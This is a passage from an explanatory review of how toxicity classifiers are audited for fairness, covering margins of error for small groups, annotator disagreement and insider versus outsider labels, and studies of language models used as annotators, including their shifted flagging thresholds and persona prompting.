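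*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) notes that "precious few" public datasets have both many items and the individual responses to each one.

### Hours of work and margins of error

Stage 1 of the MuTox re-annotation took between 49 and 73 person-hours. Annotating 1.8 million comments would take 60,000 person-hours if four people each spent 30 seconds on every comment. Six annotators would each need about five years of full-time work to finish, while 9,000 would each need less than seven hours.

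The benefit is a more precise error rate for each group. If a classifier wrongly flags a share *p* of *n* harmless samples, the usual 95% margin of error is:

Margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the observed false positive rate on the 1,970 harmless comments about transgender people is 10%, its margin of error is 1.3 percentage points. If an audit set had only 40 harmless samples about a group, the margin would be 9 points, and the true rate could be from about 1% to 19%.

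The smaller margin holds only for classifiers that were not trained on these comments. Borkan and colleagues report a total of 1,804,875 comments, which is within one comment of the size of the dataset's training portion, so their group counts probably come from that portion too. The two held-out portions contain 42,870 comments with identity labels, about a tenth as many as the training portion. If each group is as common there as in the training portion, a developer who trained on Civil Comments has only about 210 harmless comments about transgender people left for testing, and the margin grows to 4 points.

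The formula breaks down when a classifier makes no mistakes, because it then gives a margin of zero. A more useful figure is the highest true error rate at which zero errors would still be plausible. For 40 samples, solving (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.05 gives a rate of about 7%, so zero errors are compatible with a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless sample in 14.

In the MuTox audit, two of the four classifiers flagged none of the 48 ambiguous samples. By the same calculation, their true flagging rate on such samples could still be about 6%. Bell and colleagues ran no significance tests because their study was exploratory. That is a fair reason not to test hypotheses, but they could still have given margins of error so that readers could see how uncertain a rate of zero is.

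With very few samples, even a large gap may be due to chance. If a classifier flags a quarter of all harmless samples, it will flag both of a group's two harmless samples by chance about 6% of the time. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates, for each group size, how extreme the result must be before it counts as evidence of bias. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) contrasts an optimist, who presumes a model fair until the data show otherwise, with a pessimist, who presumes the opposite. If a group is small enough, the data can't overturn either presumption, so the conclusion depends on which one the evaluator starts with.

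*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) concludes that broad representation of groups matters at least as much in test data as in training data. A team could achieve this with a crowd or by searching for the right samples. Only 0.6% of the identity-labelled training comments mention transgender people, even after preselection. To measure a false positive rate of 10% with a margin of 3 points, an auditor needs about 384 harmless samples that mention them, and would have to label some 79,000 of these comments at random to find that many. If a search supplied 490 comments that mention transgender people, three careful annotators working at the MuTox pace could each label all of them in about four to six hours. However, the audit would cover only the kinds of mention that the search can find.

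### More comments or more annotators per comment

With a fixed budget, each extra rating of one comment means one fewer new comment can be rated. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) examined evaluations in which people rate the output of competing systems. Rating every document once gave more stable rankings of the systems than rating half as many documents twice, so the paper recommends spending the budget on more items.

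Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, advise dataset makers to consider more annotators per item, though their results suggest that the right number depends on the measure. They resampled a dataset of 107,620 social media comments to simulate two models, one with 30% of its answers altered at random, and looked for the smallest number of judgements needed to tell the two apart. Accuracy, precision and recall, which reduce each comment to one label, worked best with one judgement per comment. Most measures that compare the full spread of opinions worked best with 10 to 40.

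Label errors matter more in an audit, which has to estimate the size of a gap, than in ranking two models. Extra labels per comment can therefore be more useful than extra comments, even though a false positive rate also uses one label per comment. Suppose annotators mistake 5% of toxic comments for harmless ones, whatever the group, and a classifier correctly flags all of these. Each flag then counts as a false positive. At the toxicity rates in Civil Comments, the mistakes add 1.9 percentage points to the false positive rate for comments that mention homosexuality and 0.4 points to the rate for comments in general. The resulting gap of 1.5 points comes entirely from annotation errors. A majority vote of three independent annotators would shrink it to about 0.2 points, so a second and third annotator are well worth paying for.

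However, the judgements are unlikely to be independent. If 9,000 people gave at least three judgements on each of 1.8 million comments, the average annotator judged at least 600 comments, and one person's unusual standard affects all of them. In the dataset that Pandita and colleagues resampled, the same five people labelled all 20 comments in a batch. When the simulation accounted for these batches, the number of judgements needed to compare the models on accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. The 1.3-point margin for transgender people is also too optimistic, because it was calculated as if every label were correct.

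### Disagreement as noise

A larger crowd cannot correct a mistake that everyone in it shares. The Civil Comments annotators judged each comment without seeing the previous one, so ten of them could misread a sarcastic reply in the same way. Jigsaw later had about 10,000 comments labelled with the previous comment visible. According to its *Research* page, missing context can reverse a significant share of judgements.

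Critics object more strongly to how disagreements between annotators are handled. If the dataset's makers keep only the most common answer from a single round of labelling, they treat the minority as mistaken, even when only the minority recognised a quotation or a reclaimed slur. Such splits are common. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports that all annotators gave the same rating to only 15% of comments in the social media dataset that Pandita and colleagues used. The five-point scale exaggerates the disagreement, since "slightly toxic" and "moderately toxic" count as different answers.

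Toxicity labels are less settled on comments that mention an identity, which are the comments a group audit most needs. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) compared African American and LGBTQ annotators with a control group. Of the comments on which they disagreed strongly with the control group, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about 50% of those without disagreement.

Not all disagreement is meaningful, though. For *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators reviewed their disagreements and sorted them by cause. They had originally given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside answers that could both be true, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and annotators often accepted the other interpretation as valid.

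Defenders of crowds can reply that Civil Comments preserves minority judgements. A score of 0.3 means that three in ten annotators objected, and researchers can study the individual votes. Marchiori Manerba, Guidotti and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Discovery within Human Raters*, used individual ratings in Jigsaw's data to look for annotator bias on sensitive topics. Collecting multiple annotations per post also helps to separate mistakes from real differences. Pachinger et al. (2025) relabelled 1,983 posts from an earlier Jigsaw dataset and found that five annotations per post were enough to capture meaningful patterns of disagreement.

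This answers only part of the objection. A score of 0.5 might mean that half the annotators applied a stricter standard, that half missed a reference, or that everybody was guessing. The votes show that people disagreed, but not why. The ToxiREX annotators could explain their disagreements only because somebody asked them to look again.

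## Keeping every annotator's judgement

A vote share of 0.3 shows that 30% of annotators objected to a comment, but not which ones. Some researchers think that publishing only the share discards the most useful part of the annotation. They argue that people disagree about toxicity partly because their experiences and values differ, so dataset makers should keep each person's answer and let users decide how to combine them. They worry that the same annotators may be repeatedly outvoted. If those annotators belong to the group a comment is about, the majority label reflects the views of outsiders, and an audit will measure a classifier's errors against those views.

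### Who gets outvoted

In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) tested whether majority labels represent all annotators equally well. They used three datasets that keep each annotator's answers: 27,665 texts that 18 people labelled for hate speech, 14,071 that 1,481 people labelled for sentiment, and 58,011 that 82 people labelled for emotion. From these they made eight yes-or-no tasks: one for hate speech, one for positive or negative sentiment, and one for each of six emotions. For each annotator, they calculated the agreement (kappa) between that person's answers and the majority labels on the same texts.

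On joy, most annotators agreed with the majority to a similar degree. On disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3. On sentiment, about a third of the annotators, more than 450 people, had very low agreement with the majority. These scores probably overstate agreement, because each annotator's own vote counted toward the majority and the texts had only three or four votes on average.

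Some low scores may come from people who were careless or misunderstood the task. Prabhakaran and colleagues used the sentiment data, which includes annotators' demographics, to test whether agreement also varied between social groups. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority, and Black annotators had an average of 0.37, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). They found no significant differences by gender or politics.

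This result is often relevant to arguments about toxicity labels, but the annotators judged whether a text sounded positive or negative, not whether it was toxic. The gap is also small compared with the variation within each group. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black annotator would agree with the majority more closely than a randomly chosen White annotator about 45% of the time. The reported test implies 2,390 scores, but only 1,481 people labelled the data. If the analysis counted some people more than once, the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

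*Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (Arhin, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) looked for a similar pattern in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a toxicity dataset whose 307 annotators were 80% white. It found that 17.4% of Black annotators had opposed a final label at least once, compared with 12% of white annotators. But annotators who label more texts have more chances to disagree, and there were so few Black annotators that 17.4% would mean 4 of 23 people or 8 of 46. Majority labels clearly match some annotators' judgements much better than others', but neither study gives strong evidence that race determines who is outvoted on toxicity.

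### Insiders and outsiders

A more direct test is to have members and non-members of a group label the same comments. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* reports such a test on 25,500 comments from Civil Comments. A third mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither. Five African American annotators, five LGBTQ annotators and five from a control group rated each comment.

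Overall, the three groups had similar standards. The control group's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ annotators. If LGBTQ annotators called 20% of comments toxic, the control group would call 19.3% toxic. The control group did not differ significantly from the African American annotators on toxicity. It was less likely than either of the other groups to see a threat, but slightly more likely than African American annotators to see an insult.

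The differences look larger on individual comments. On about 12% of comments, the African American or LGBTQ average differed from the control group's by at least one point on a four-point scale, about equally often in each direction. Some of these differences must be due to chance. If ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, two panels of five from the same population will differ by at least a full point more than a tenth of the time. A second control group would have shown how much of the 12% was due to chance. The annotators had passed a screening test that explained the right answer whenever they got one wrong, which may have brought their standards closer together.

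In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) found clearer differences. They took 2,520 ToxiGen statements about eight groups and added 4,302 versions in which a language model had written a conversation around the statement. Six people in the United States rated each post from 1 to 5. Three were insiders, who belonged to the group the post was about, and three were outsiders. Scores above 3 counted as toxic.

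Insiders and outsiders labelled 27.5% of posts differently. Outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than insiders did, but in content about Asian people they more often missed harm that insiders saw.

Two panels of three annotators often disagree with each other even when they come from the same population. If 70% of people would call a post toxic, two random panels will reach different majorities 34% of the time. The 27.5% figure is therefore a poor measure of how far insiders and outsiders differ. The direction of the differences is better evidence, because chance alone would not make outsiders consistently harsher about some groups and more lenient about another.

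The wording of the question may explain why the two studies differ. Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic to the group it was about, so outsiders had to guess how other people would react. Annotators of the Civil Comments sample judged whether a comment was likely to make people leave a discussion, so they did not have to speak for a particular group. Outsiders may judge toxicity much as insiders do and still overestimate how much a statement would offend insiders.

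Outsiders' caution can hide false positives in an audit. Suppose insiders label 100 comments about their group harmless, but outsiders label 15 of them toxic. A classifier flags 20 of the 100, including those 15. Its false positive rate is 20% by the insiders' labels but only 5.9% (5 of 85 harmless comments) by the outsiders' labels.

Suvarna and colleagues recommend insiders' labels as the standard, and they trained the same language model on three sets of labels. The model agreed with insiders on 75.2% of test posts when trained on insiders' labels, 74.9% when trained on a majority vote of both groups, and 72.3% when trained on outsiders' labels. Insiders had also labelled the test posts, which favoured the first model, yet it beat the second by only 2 of 669 posts. Giving insiders half the votes seems to preserve most of the benefit of their labels, at least for training.

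### Beliefs and race

A person's group membership is only a rough guide to how they will judge a post. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured annotators' beliefs as well as their identities. In one study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts. In the other, 173 people rated 571 posts, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rating each post. The annotators also answered questions about their attitudes, including a set designed to measure racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists.

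In the first study, annotators with higher scores for racist beliefs found anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). Those beliefs accounted for about 26% of the variation in the offensiveness ratings. Black annotators rated the same posts as slightly more offensive than white annotators did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but race accounted for only about 1% of the variation. In the second study, the links with beliefs were weaker but in the same direction.

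Sap and colleagues also included posts in African American English (AAE), a group of dialects common among Black Americans. They expected white annotators to find these posts more toxic than Black annotators would, but race made no significant difference. In the second study, conservative annotators rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberal annotators did.

Classifiers could learn these differences. *Variationist* (2024), a paper about a tool for exploring language data, gives an example from a hate speech corpus in which the word "gay" was a stronger sign of a hateful label when the annotator was straight. A classifier trained mostly on straight annotators' labels might therefore link the word more strongly to hate. But the example does not show whether straight and gay annotators labelled the same posts, so some of the difference may come from the posts.

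### One standard or many opinions

The value of a dissenting vote depends on what the annotators were asked to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the distinction between prescriptive guidelines, which ask annotators to apply a set standard, and descriptive ones, which ask for their own opinions.

To test how much the instructions matter, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

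| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Annotators given detailed guidelines were far more consistent, while those given a short definition agreed no more than those asked for their personal opinions. The short-definition group also disagreed on much the same posts as the opinion group, so they probably relied on their own views.

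Many toxicity datasets may be in the same position. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity is one sentence long, and the MuTox definition refers to what people "typically" consider offensive. Labels collected with such definitions may look as if annotators applied a shared standard, when they are closer to the results of a small opinion poll. Röttger and colleagues call this an undesirable middle ground, because annotators don't apply one standard consistently and their labels don't represent a known range of opinion.

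They therefore want dataset makers to choose one kind of guideline and say which they chose. The choice changes what a disagreement means. Under prescriptive guidelines, a split vote shows that an annotator misapplied a rule or that the rule is unclear, and the makers should correct the label or clarify the rule. Under descriptive guidelines, the split may reflect real differences in judgement, and low agreement doesn't indicate poor quality. A user who doesn't know which kind the makers used can't tell whether to correct the minority's votes or study them.

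Annotators can agree perfectly when they follow a prescriptive standard that is unfair, such as a rule that every slur is toxic, including those that a group has reclaimed. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators also record which guideline they applied to each sample. If a rule turned out to be unfair, the dataset's makers could then find the labels based on it.

### A possibly reclaimed slur

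In one English clip from the MuTox re-annotation, the speaker calls a man "your below average n\*\*\*a". The word is a racist insult from some speakers and a reclaimed slur from others. Bell and colleagues had instructed annotators not to infer who was speaking, and the final label was "Cannot say".

This is a reasonable label under that instruction. Guessing someone's race from a few seconds of speech is unreliable, and a dataset that relied on such guesses would contain the annotators' stereotypes. But Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may skew the labels for some dialects. If annotators regularly label clips with reclaimed slurs "Cannot say", few such clips will be among the samples labelled harmless. A classifier could then flag every reclaimed slur while barely raising its false positive rate on those samples. Bell and colleagues also report how often classifiers flagged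 ambiguous samples, which helps, but those samples also include possible jokes and sentences that break off.

If the makers had published the vote distribution, it might have shown, say, four answers of "Yes", two of "No" and four of "Cannot say". Users could then have seen that annotators disagreed about the clip, but they couldn't have told from the votes alone whether the recording was muffled or the annotators needed to know the speaker's identity.

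If Black annotators had all recognised a familiar, friendly use of the word, "No" would be a well-founded label. But they might have disagreed, because "below average" belittles the man whoever is speaking. In the second study by Sap and colleagues, conservative annotators rated AAE posts containing this word as much more racist than others did, so a panel chosen only by race could still disagree. And if Black annotators had to follow the same instruction to ignore the speaker's identity, they too should have answered "Cannot say", so recruiting them would have achieved little unless the makers had also changed that rule.

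The makers could instead have recorded what the answer depends on. Arhin and colleagues tried this when they relabelled 100 texts from each of three datasets, asking, among other things, whether an offensive text would be normal if a member of the group it mentions had said it. Annotators could have labelled the MuTox clip "toxic" if the speaker was outside the group and "not toxic" if the speaker belonged to it, without guessing which was true.

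In the trial, this label matched a more general one, whether the text could be acceptable in any circumstances, on at least 96% of texts. The extra question would therefore add little for most texts, and a team could save time by asking it only when a text contains a slur that some people have reclaimed.

### Mistakes, weak predictors and prejudice

Defenders of a single label point out that some disagreement is error. In a simulation with offensive Twitter posts, *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (2021) found that individual annotators matched the reference labels 77% of the time on average, ranging from about 38% to 98%, while the majority vote matched them 87% of the time. The reference labels came from earlier annotation of the same posts, so the comparison shows that a majority is more consistent with earlier annotators than the average individual is, but doesn't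 necessarily show that it is more often correct. Still, an annotator who matches only 38% of the labels is more likely to be confused or careless than to have noticed something most others missed.

The five categories into which the *ToxiREX* annotators sorted their disagreements offer a way to separate mistakes from differences of opinion:

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Error | At least one annotator made a mistake |
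| Orthogonal | The answers differ but can all be true |
| Conditional | The disagreement follows from an earlier one |
| Subjective | The annotators interpret the comment differently, and each accepts the other reading as valid |
| Disjunct | None of the other categories explains the disagreement |

Depending on the question, errors alone explained the disagreement on 2% to 21% of comments, and subjective differences alone on 0% to 19%. Neither kind is rare enough to ignore. The analysis covered only 47 English comments, all of which the annotators agreed were toxic, and their disagreements were about what the comments implied. The percentages therefore do not measure how often disagreement about whether a comment is toxic comes from a mistake.

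Separating annotation errors from genuine disagreement takes more work than storing votes. For VariErr, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, four annotators explained each of their labels and then judged whether each explanation was valid, which added 7,732 judgements for 500 items. A toxicity team could limit this step to disputed samples that mention a group, since those affect a fairness audit most.

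Another objection is that demographics predict individual judgements poorly, as the results for race in the study by Sap and colleagues suggest. A panel of three gay men does not represent gay men in general, and treating it as representative would replace one crude label with another. This is a good argument against inferring an annotator's views from a demographic category, but a weaker one against keeping individual answers, which show how a person judges comments whatever category the person belongs to. Group labels are useful when the question is about a group, for example whether its members find a classifier's flags reasonable. But Röttger and colleagues warn that a representative answer would take dozens or even hundreds of annotators per sample, far more than the three insiders in ModelCitizens.

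Dissent can reflect an annotator's prejudice as well as a view the majority has ignored. In the study by Sap and colleagues, annotators who found anti-Black posts harmless tended to score higher for racist beliefs. Keeping their votes is useful for research, but giving them equal weight in a classifier could leave Black users with less protection. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), which argues for keeping disagreement, accepts that amplifying some people's voices might harm others. Dataset makers can keep every judgement without deciding whose should count, but someone has to decide before a website can use the data to remove comments.

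### Scoring a classifier against many opinions

If a sample has no single correct label, an evaluator can compare the classifier's output with the annotators' votes. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that training on a single label makes a model overconfident about ambiguous samples. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) concludes that when variation in labels is not due to error, both training and evaluation should use the full distribution of labels.

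*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition built on this idea. In one task, systems predicted the share of annotators who would choose each label. In the other, they predicted each annotator's answer, and the score on yes-or-no questions was the average share of predictions that were wrong. The 2025 datasets covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and inference, while the 2023 edition covered misogyny, hate speech and offensive language.

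Suppose six of ten annotators call a comment toxic. Classifier A gives it a 0.9 probability of being toxic, and classifier B gives it 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, both classifiers label it toxic, as the majority did. Measures that compare the classifier's probabilities with the distribution of annotators' labels give the two classifiers different scores, as the table shows. In the table, *h* is the share of annotators who chose a label, and *p* is the probability the classifier gave it.

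| Measure (0 is a perfect match) | Calculation, summed over both labels | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan distance | absolute value of *h* − *p* | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Squared error | (*p* − *h*)² | 0.18 | 0.005 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | *h* × ln(*h*/*p*) | 0.31 | 0.005 |

Leonardelli and colleagues used the Manhattan distance for yes-or-no labels, because earlier research had found that cross-entropy, their previous measure, sometimes gave counterintuitive results. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises a classifier heavily for giving a low probability to a label that many annotators chose. The paper rejects a common check of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, because that check considers only the most likely label.

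A vote share from a few annotators is a rough estimate, so a classifier may score worse because it fails to match random variation in the votes. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) describes a safeguard for data with 100 annotators. The researchers trained models on the answers of 80 and tested them against the other 20. Most toxicity datasets have too few votes per sample to split this way.

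These measures also do not show whether a classifier suppresses harmless speech about a group. In the example, a score of 0.3 would have the same Manhattan distance as classifier A's 0.9, although 0.3 underestimates the share of people who object and 0.9 overestimates it. An auditor who wants to find over-flagging should keep the sign of each difference and average the signed differences separately for each group.

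A website must either remove a comment or leave it up, so calculating a false positive rate requires a rule that turns annotators' votes into a single label. With individual judgements, an auditor can try several rules, such as a simple majority, a majority of insiders, or a requirement that two thirds of annotators object. If comments about a group have a higher false positive rate under every reasonable rule, the finding does not depend on whose standard the auditor prefers. If the gap appears only under insiders' labels, the auditor can report both results and say whose labels would have to be right for the classifier to be fair.

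## Labels produced by language models

Labelling text through discussions, crowds or panels of insiders takes many hours of human work. Bell and colleagues covered only two of MuTox's 30 languages because their procedure was slow. Language models label text quickly and cheaply, and many researchers now use them in place of some or all of their annotators.

Besides saving money, a multilingual model can label text in languages for which a team has no annotators, although nearly all the evidence on accuracy comes from English. A single model also applies a more uniform threshold for toxicity than thousands of annotators do. Machine labelling spares people hours of reading abuse, which earlier research has linked to stress and depression. Researchers disagree about how accurate the labels are, especially on harmless samples that mention a group.

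### How TRuST combines human and machine labels

Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, describe a dataset of about 298,000 English texts. People labelled 11,498 of them and models labelled the rest, in five steps:

1. The team merged five existing datasets. One was ToxiGen, whose original labels assume that GPT-3 wrote a toxic text whenever it received a toxic prompt.
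2. Six students, after three rounds of training, labelled a subset for target group (24 options, including "no target"), toxicity and span, meaning the words that make a text toxic. If a student thought an earlier label was wrong, all the available students relabelled the sample and the majority decided.
3. The team set aside 495 of these samples for tuning and 982 for testing, which left about 10,000 for training.
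4. They compared two kinds of model on the test samples. They fine-tuned small, older language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which means training them further on the students' labels. Larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet received only instructions and, in some runs, a few examples.
5. The best model for each question labelled the remaining 287,000 texts.

The students' agreement on toxicity was 0.56 by Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that works for any number of annotators. The fine-tuned models did best on all three questions. RoBERTa matched 79% of the students' toxicity labels, and BERT matched 76% of their target labels. Among the larger models, OpenAI's o4-mini did best on toxicity, at 78%. With 982 test samples, the margin of error on each figure is about 2.5 percentage points, so RoBERTa's lead over o4-mini may be due to chance.

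Because the team tested the models against human labels before using them, readers know roughly how often the machine labels are wrong. But accuracy alone does not show whether a model more often labels harmless samples toxic or misses toxic ones. RoBERTa found 82% of the toxic samples, and about 76% of the samples it labelled toxic were toxic, which implies that it labelled about 23% of the harmless samples toxic. o4-mini, which was almost as accurate overall, labelled about a third of the harmless samples toxic.

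Atil and colleagues prefer models that err toward flagging text as toxic, because they consider missed toxicity worse than a false alarm. That may suit a moderation system, but in an audit the false alarms would remove almost a quarter of the harmless samples from the calculation.

The human-labelled test set is also too small to check the machine labels for each group. Accuracy on toxicity ranged from 41% to 100% across groups and models, but the test set has only 16 samples about Native Americans and 7 about Arabs.

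### "Avoid automation"

Bell and colleagues advise against machine labelling. They argue that toxicity is subjective and depends on context, that most samples are ambiguous in some way, and that many require long discussion and knowledge of history and politics. They think annotation without humans is unlikely to capture this.

They did not test the claim. Their paper compares four toxicity classifiers, but none of its experiments use a language model as an annotator. It also dates from November 2024, before most of the models that researchers have since tested were released. All three annotators agreed on 66% of samples before any formal review, which fits poorly with the claim that most samples are ambiguous. Three people can agree and still overlook a second meaning, but many of the clips were probably straightforward.

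The advice is also narrower than its heading, "Avoid automation", suggests. It is only against labelling without people, which doesn't rule out having people check a model's work. The team did this itself when its annotators corrected machine-made transcripts.

The argument is strongest for samples that people disagree about. A model can give such a sample the same label over many runs, which looks like certainty. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) measured how 23 open models spread their probability over five possible answers. On a scale from 0 (all the probability on one answer) to 1 (an even spread), models trained to follow instructions averaged 0.27.

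One of their examples is a Reddit comment that swears about old men telling women what to do with their bodies. Of four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When the researchers told a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to answer as a woman, it gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84%. A dataset maker who saw only that label would not know the women had disagreed.

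### Current models as hate speech raters

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, gave nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, the questionnaire behind the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. For that corpus, 11,143 people had rated social media comments on ten questions, which range from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. The researchers used a Rasch model, a statistical method that separates how hateful a comment is from how easily a rater flags comments:

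log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here pₖ is the probability that the rater chooses answer *k*, and pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next milder answer. A more hateful comment has a higher θ, and a question that requires a more hateful comment for the same answer has a higher δ. The rater's own threshold is α, and τₖ is the extra step needed to reach answer *k*. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed θ and δ at the values from human ratings, so α measures how a language model's threshold compares with people's.

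All nine models had lower thresholds for flagging comments than the median human. In a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have higher thresholds (a correlation of 0.52). Newer models may therefore come closer to the human median, though capability accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in thresholds.

The results also depended on the question. All nine models applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their other answers would predict. They were generally less likely than expected to label a comment as dehumanising or as calling for violence or genocide. A project that asks a model only whether a text is hate speech therefore uses the question on which these models over-flagged.

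The models' thresholds varied by group, which makes them harder to correct than a low threshold that was the same for every group. In 82 of 126 combinations of model and target group, the threshold differed significantly from what the model's other ratings would predict. All nine models flagged comments targeting Muslims more readily than expected, and most did the same for comments targeting Jewish people. Most flagged comments targeting gay people less readily than expected. For comments targeting Black people, the more capable models generally had higher thresholds than expected, and the less capable ones had lower thresholds.

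If an audit used labels from one of these models, it might undercount false positives on comments about Muslims, as can happen with cautious outsiders' labels. It might also overcount false positives on comments about gay people, because the model might label some abuse harmless and a classifier that correctly flagged it would appear to be wrong. The size of the effect on harmless mentions is uncertain, because the experiment used comments that people thought targeted a group.

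Some models were also sensitive to question order. When the researchers reversed it, the four least capable models became significantly less likely to flag text. The largest change was in GPT-OSS 120B, whose odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by a factor of 1.84. If it had previously chosen each answer half the time, it would now choose the more hateful one 35% of the time.

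### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

A model that matches 80% of majority labels may be better or worse than a typical annotator, since individual annotators also disagree with the majority. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) therefore proposed comparing the model with individual annotators. That test requires the same people to label every sample, which rules out most crowd datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement.

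Their test draws samples at random from the dataset, with repeats allowed, and takes three human labels for each. It calculates the annotators' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha), replaces one of the three labels with the model's, and calculates agreement again. A small loss is acceptable because the model is so much cheaper. By default, the limit is a tenth of the human disagreement:

Adjusted gap = (agreement with the model − human agreement) + 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

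For example, if the agreement among three people is 0.50, the agreement for the panel with the model may fall to 0.45. The test repeats the draw hundreds of times, and the model passes if the adjusted gap is above zero in at least 95% of the draws. About 100 samples are often enough.

Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With each model's best prompt, 47% of the model-dataset pairings passed. No model passed on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which is consistent with the shifted thresholds that Sachdeva and Boudol found. On ConvAbuse, a dataset of abuse in conversations with AI systems, replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro left agreement almost unchanged (0.73 compared with 0.72). Success on one kind of abuse is therefore weak evidence of success on another, and each project has to run its own test.

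A model can also pass the test overall but fail it for one group of annotators. On DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety, four models passed when the test used all annotators. When Omar and colleagues repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. The other three, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed among Latinx annotators. A failure means only that the data did not show the model to be good enough, not that they showed it to be worse, and with 13 tests a model could fail one by chance. But all three failed in the same group, which makes chance alone a less likely explanation.

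The test cannot detect mistakes that the model shares with the human annotators. It also averages over all samples, so a model could pass the test on a large dataset and still mislabel the few harmless samples that mention a particular group. An auditor should therefore run it on samples that mention groups, and separately for each group where there are enough samples.

### Estimating what a group thinks

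The strongest case for models comes from a different task, estimating what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested models on 120 comments, each of which at least 50 members of the relevant group had rated for themselves. For women's judgements, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers.

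The reason is that a few people are a poor sample of a group. Amin and colleagues divide the expected squared error of an average of *k* estimates into three parts:

Error = bias² + cV + (1 − c)V/k

Bias is the average error, V is the variance of single estimates around their own average, and c is the correlation between the errors of two estimates. Adding more estimates shrinks only the last part. A random sample of women answering for themselves has no bias, but their answers vary a lot. A model's answers hardly vary, so almost all of its error is bias.

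Suppose 70% of women would call a comment toxic. One woman's answer counts as 0% or 100%, so its expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. For the average of five women it is 0.042. A model that always answered 50% would have a squared error of 0.04, slightly better than the five women even though it is 20 percentage points off. The result is therefore less impressive than it sounds, though it is useful to a project that can afford only two or three annotators per sample. An audit averages over many samples, which reduces the women's random errors but not the model's bias.

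The advantage also shrinks for the groups that are hardest to recruit. On DICES-350, the tested model's error grew as groups became more specific and was generally larger for less common racial groups. People also did better than most of the models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Turning on a model's reasoning mode often increased its bias. In that mode, models tended to apply a definition of toxicity instead of estimating what the group would say.

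### Giving the model a persona

Some researchers put an annotator's demographic profile in the prompt and ask the model to answer as that person would. If this worked, a dataset maker could get the labels that members of a group would give without recruiting them.

Occhipinti and colleagues tested prompts that give the model a demographic profile, using Reddit comments that people of known gender, age, race and education had rated for offensiveness. They compared the spread of the model's answers with the spread of each group's ratings on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Without any profile, the models came closest to the ratings of White and college-educated annotators. When the researchers told instruction-following models to answer as a Black annotator, the similarity to Black annotators' ratings fell by 0.074. On a five-point rating scale, this is like moving about 30% of the answers one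 step further from the group's ratings.

The profiles shifted the models' ratings in roughly the right direction but too far. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators' average rating was 0.052 above the overall average, and the corresponding profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's average was only 0.003 above the overall average, but the profile "woman" raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The models seem to have reproduced a stereotype that these groups take offence easily. In versions of the same models without instruction training, the ratings moved slightly closer to the groups' ratings.

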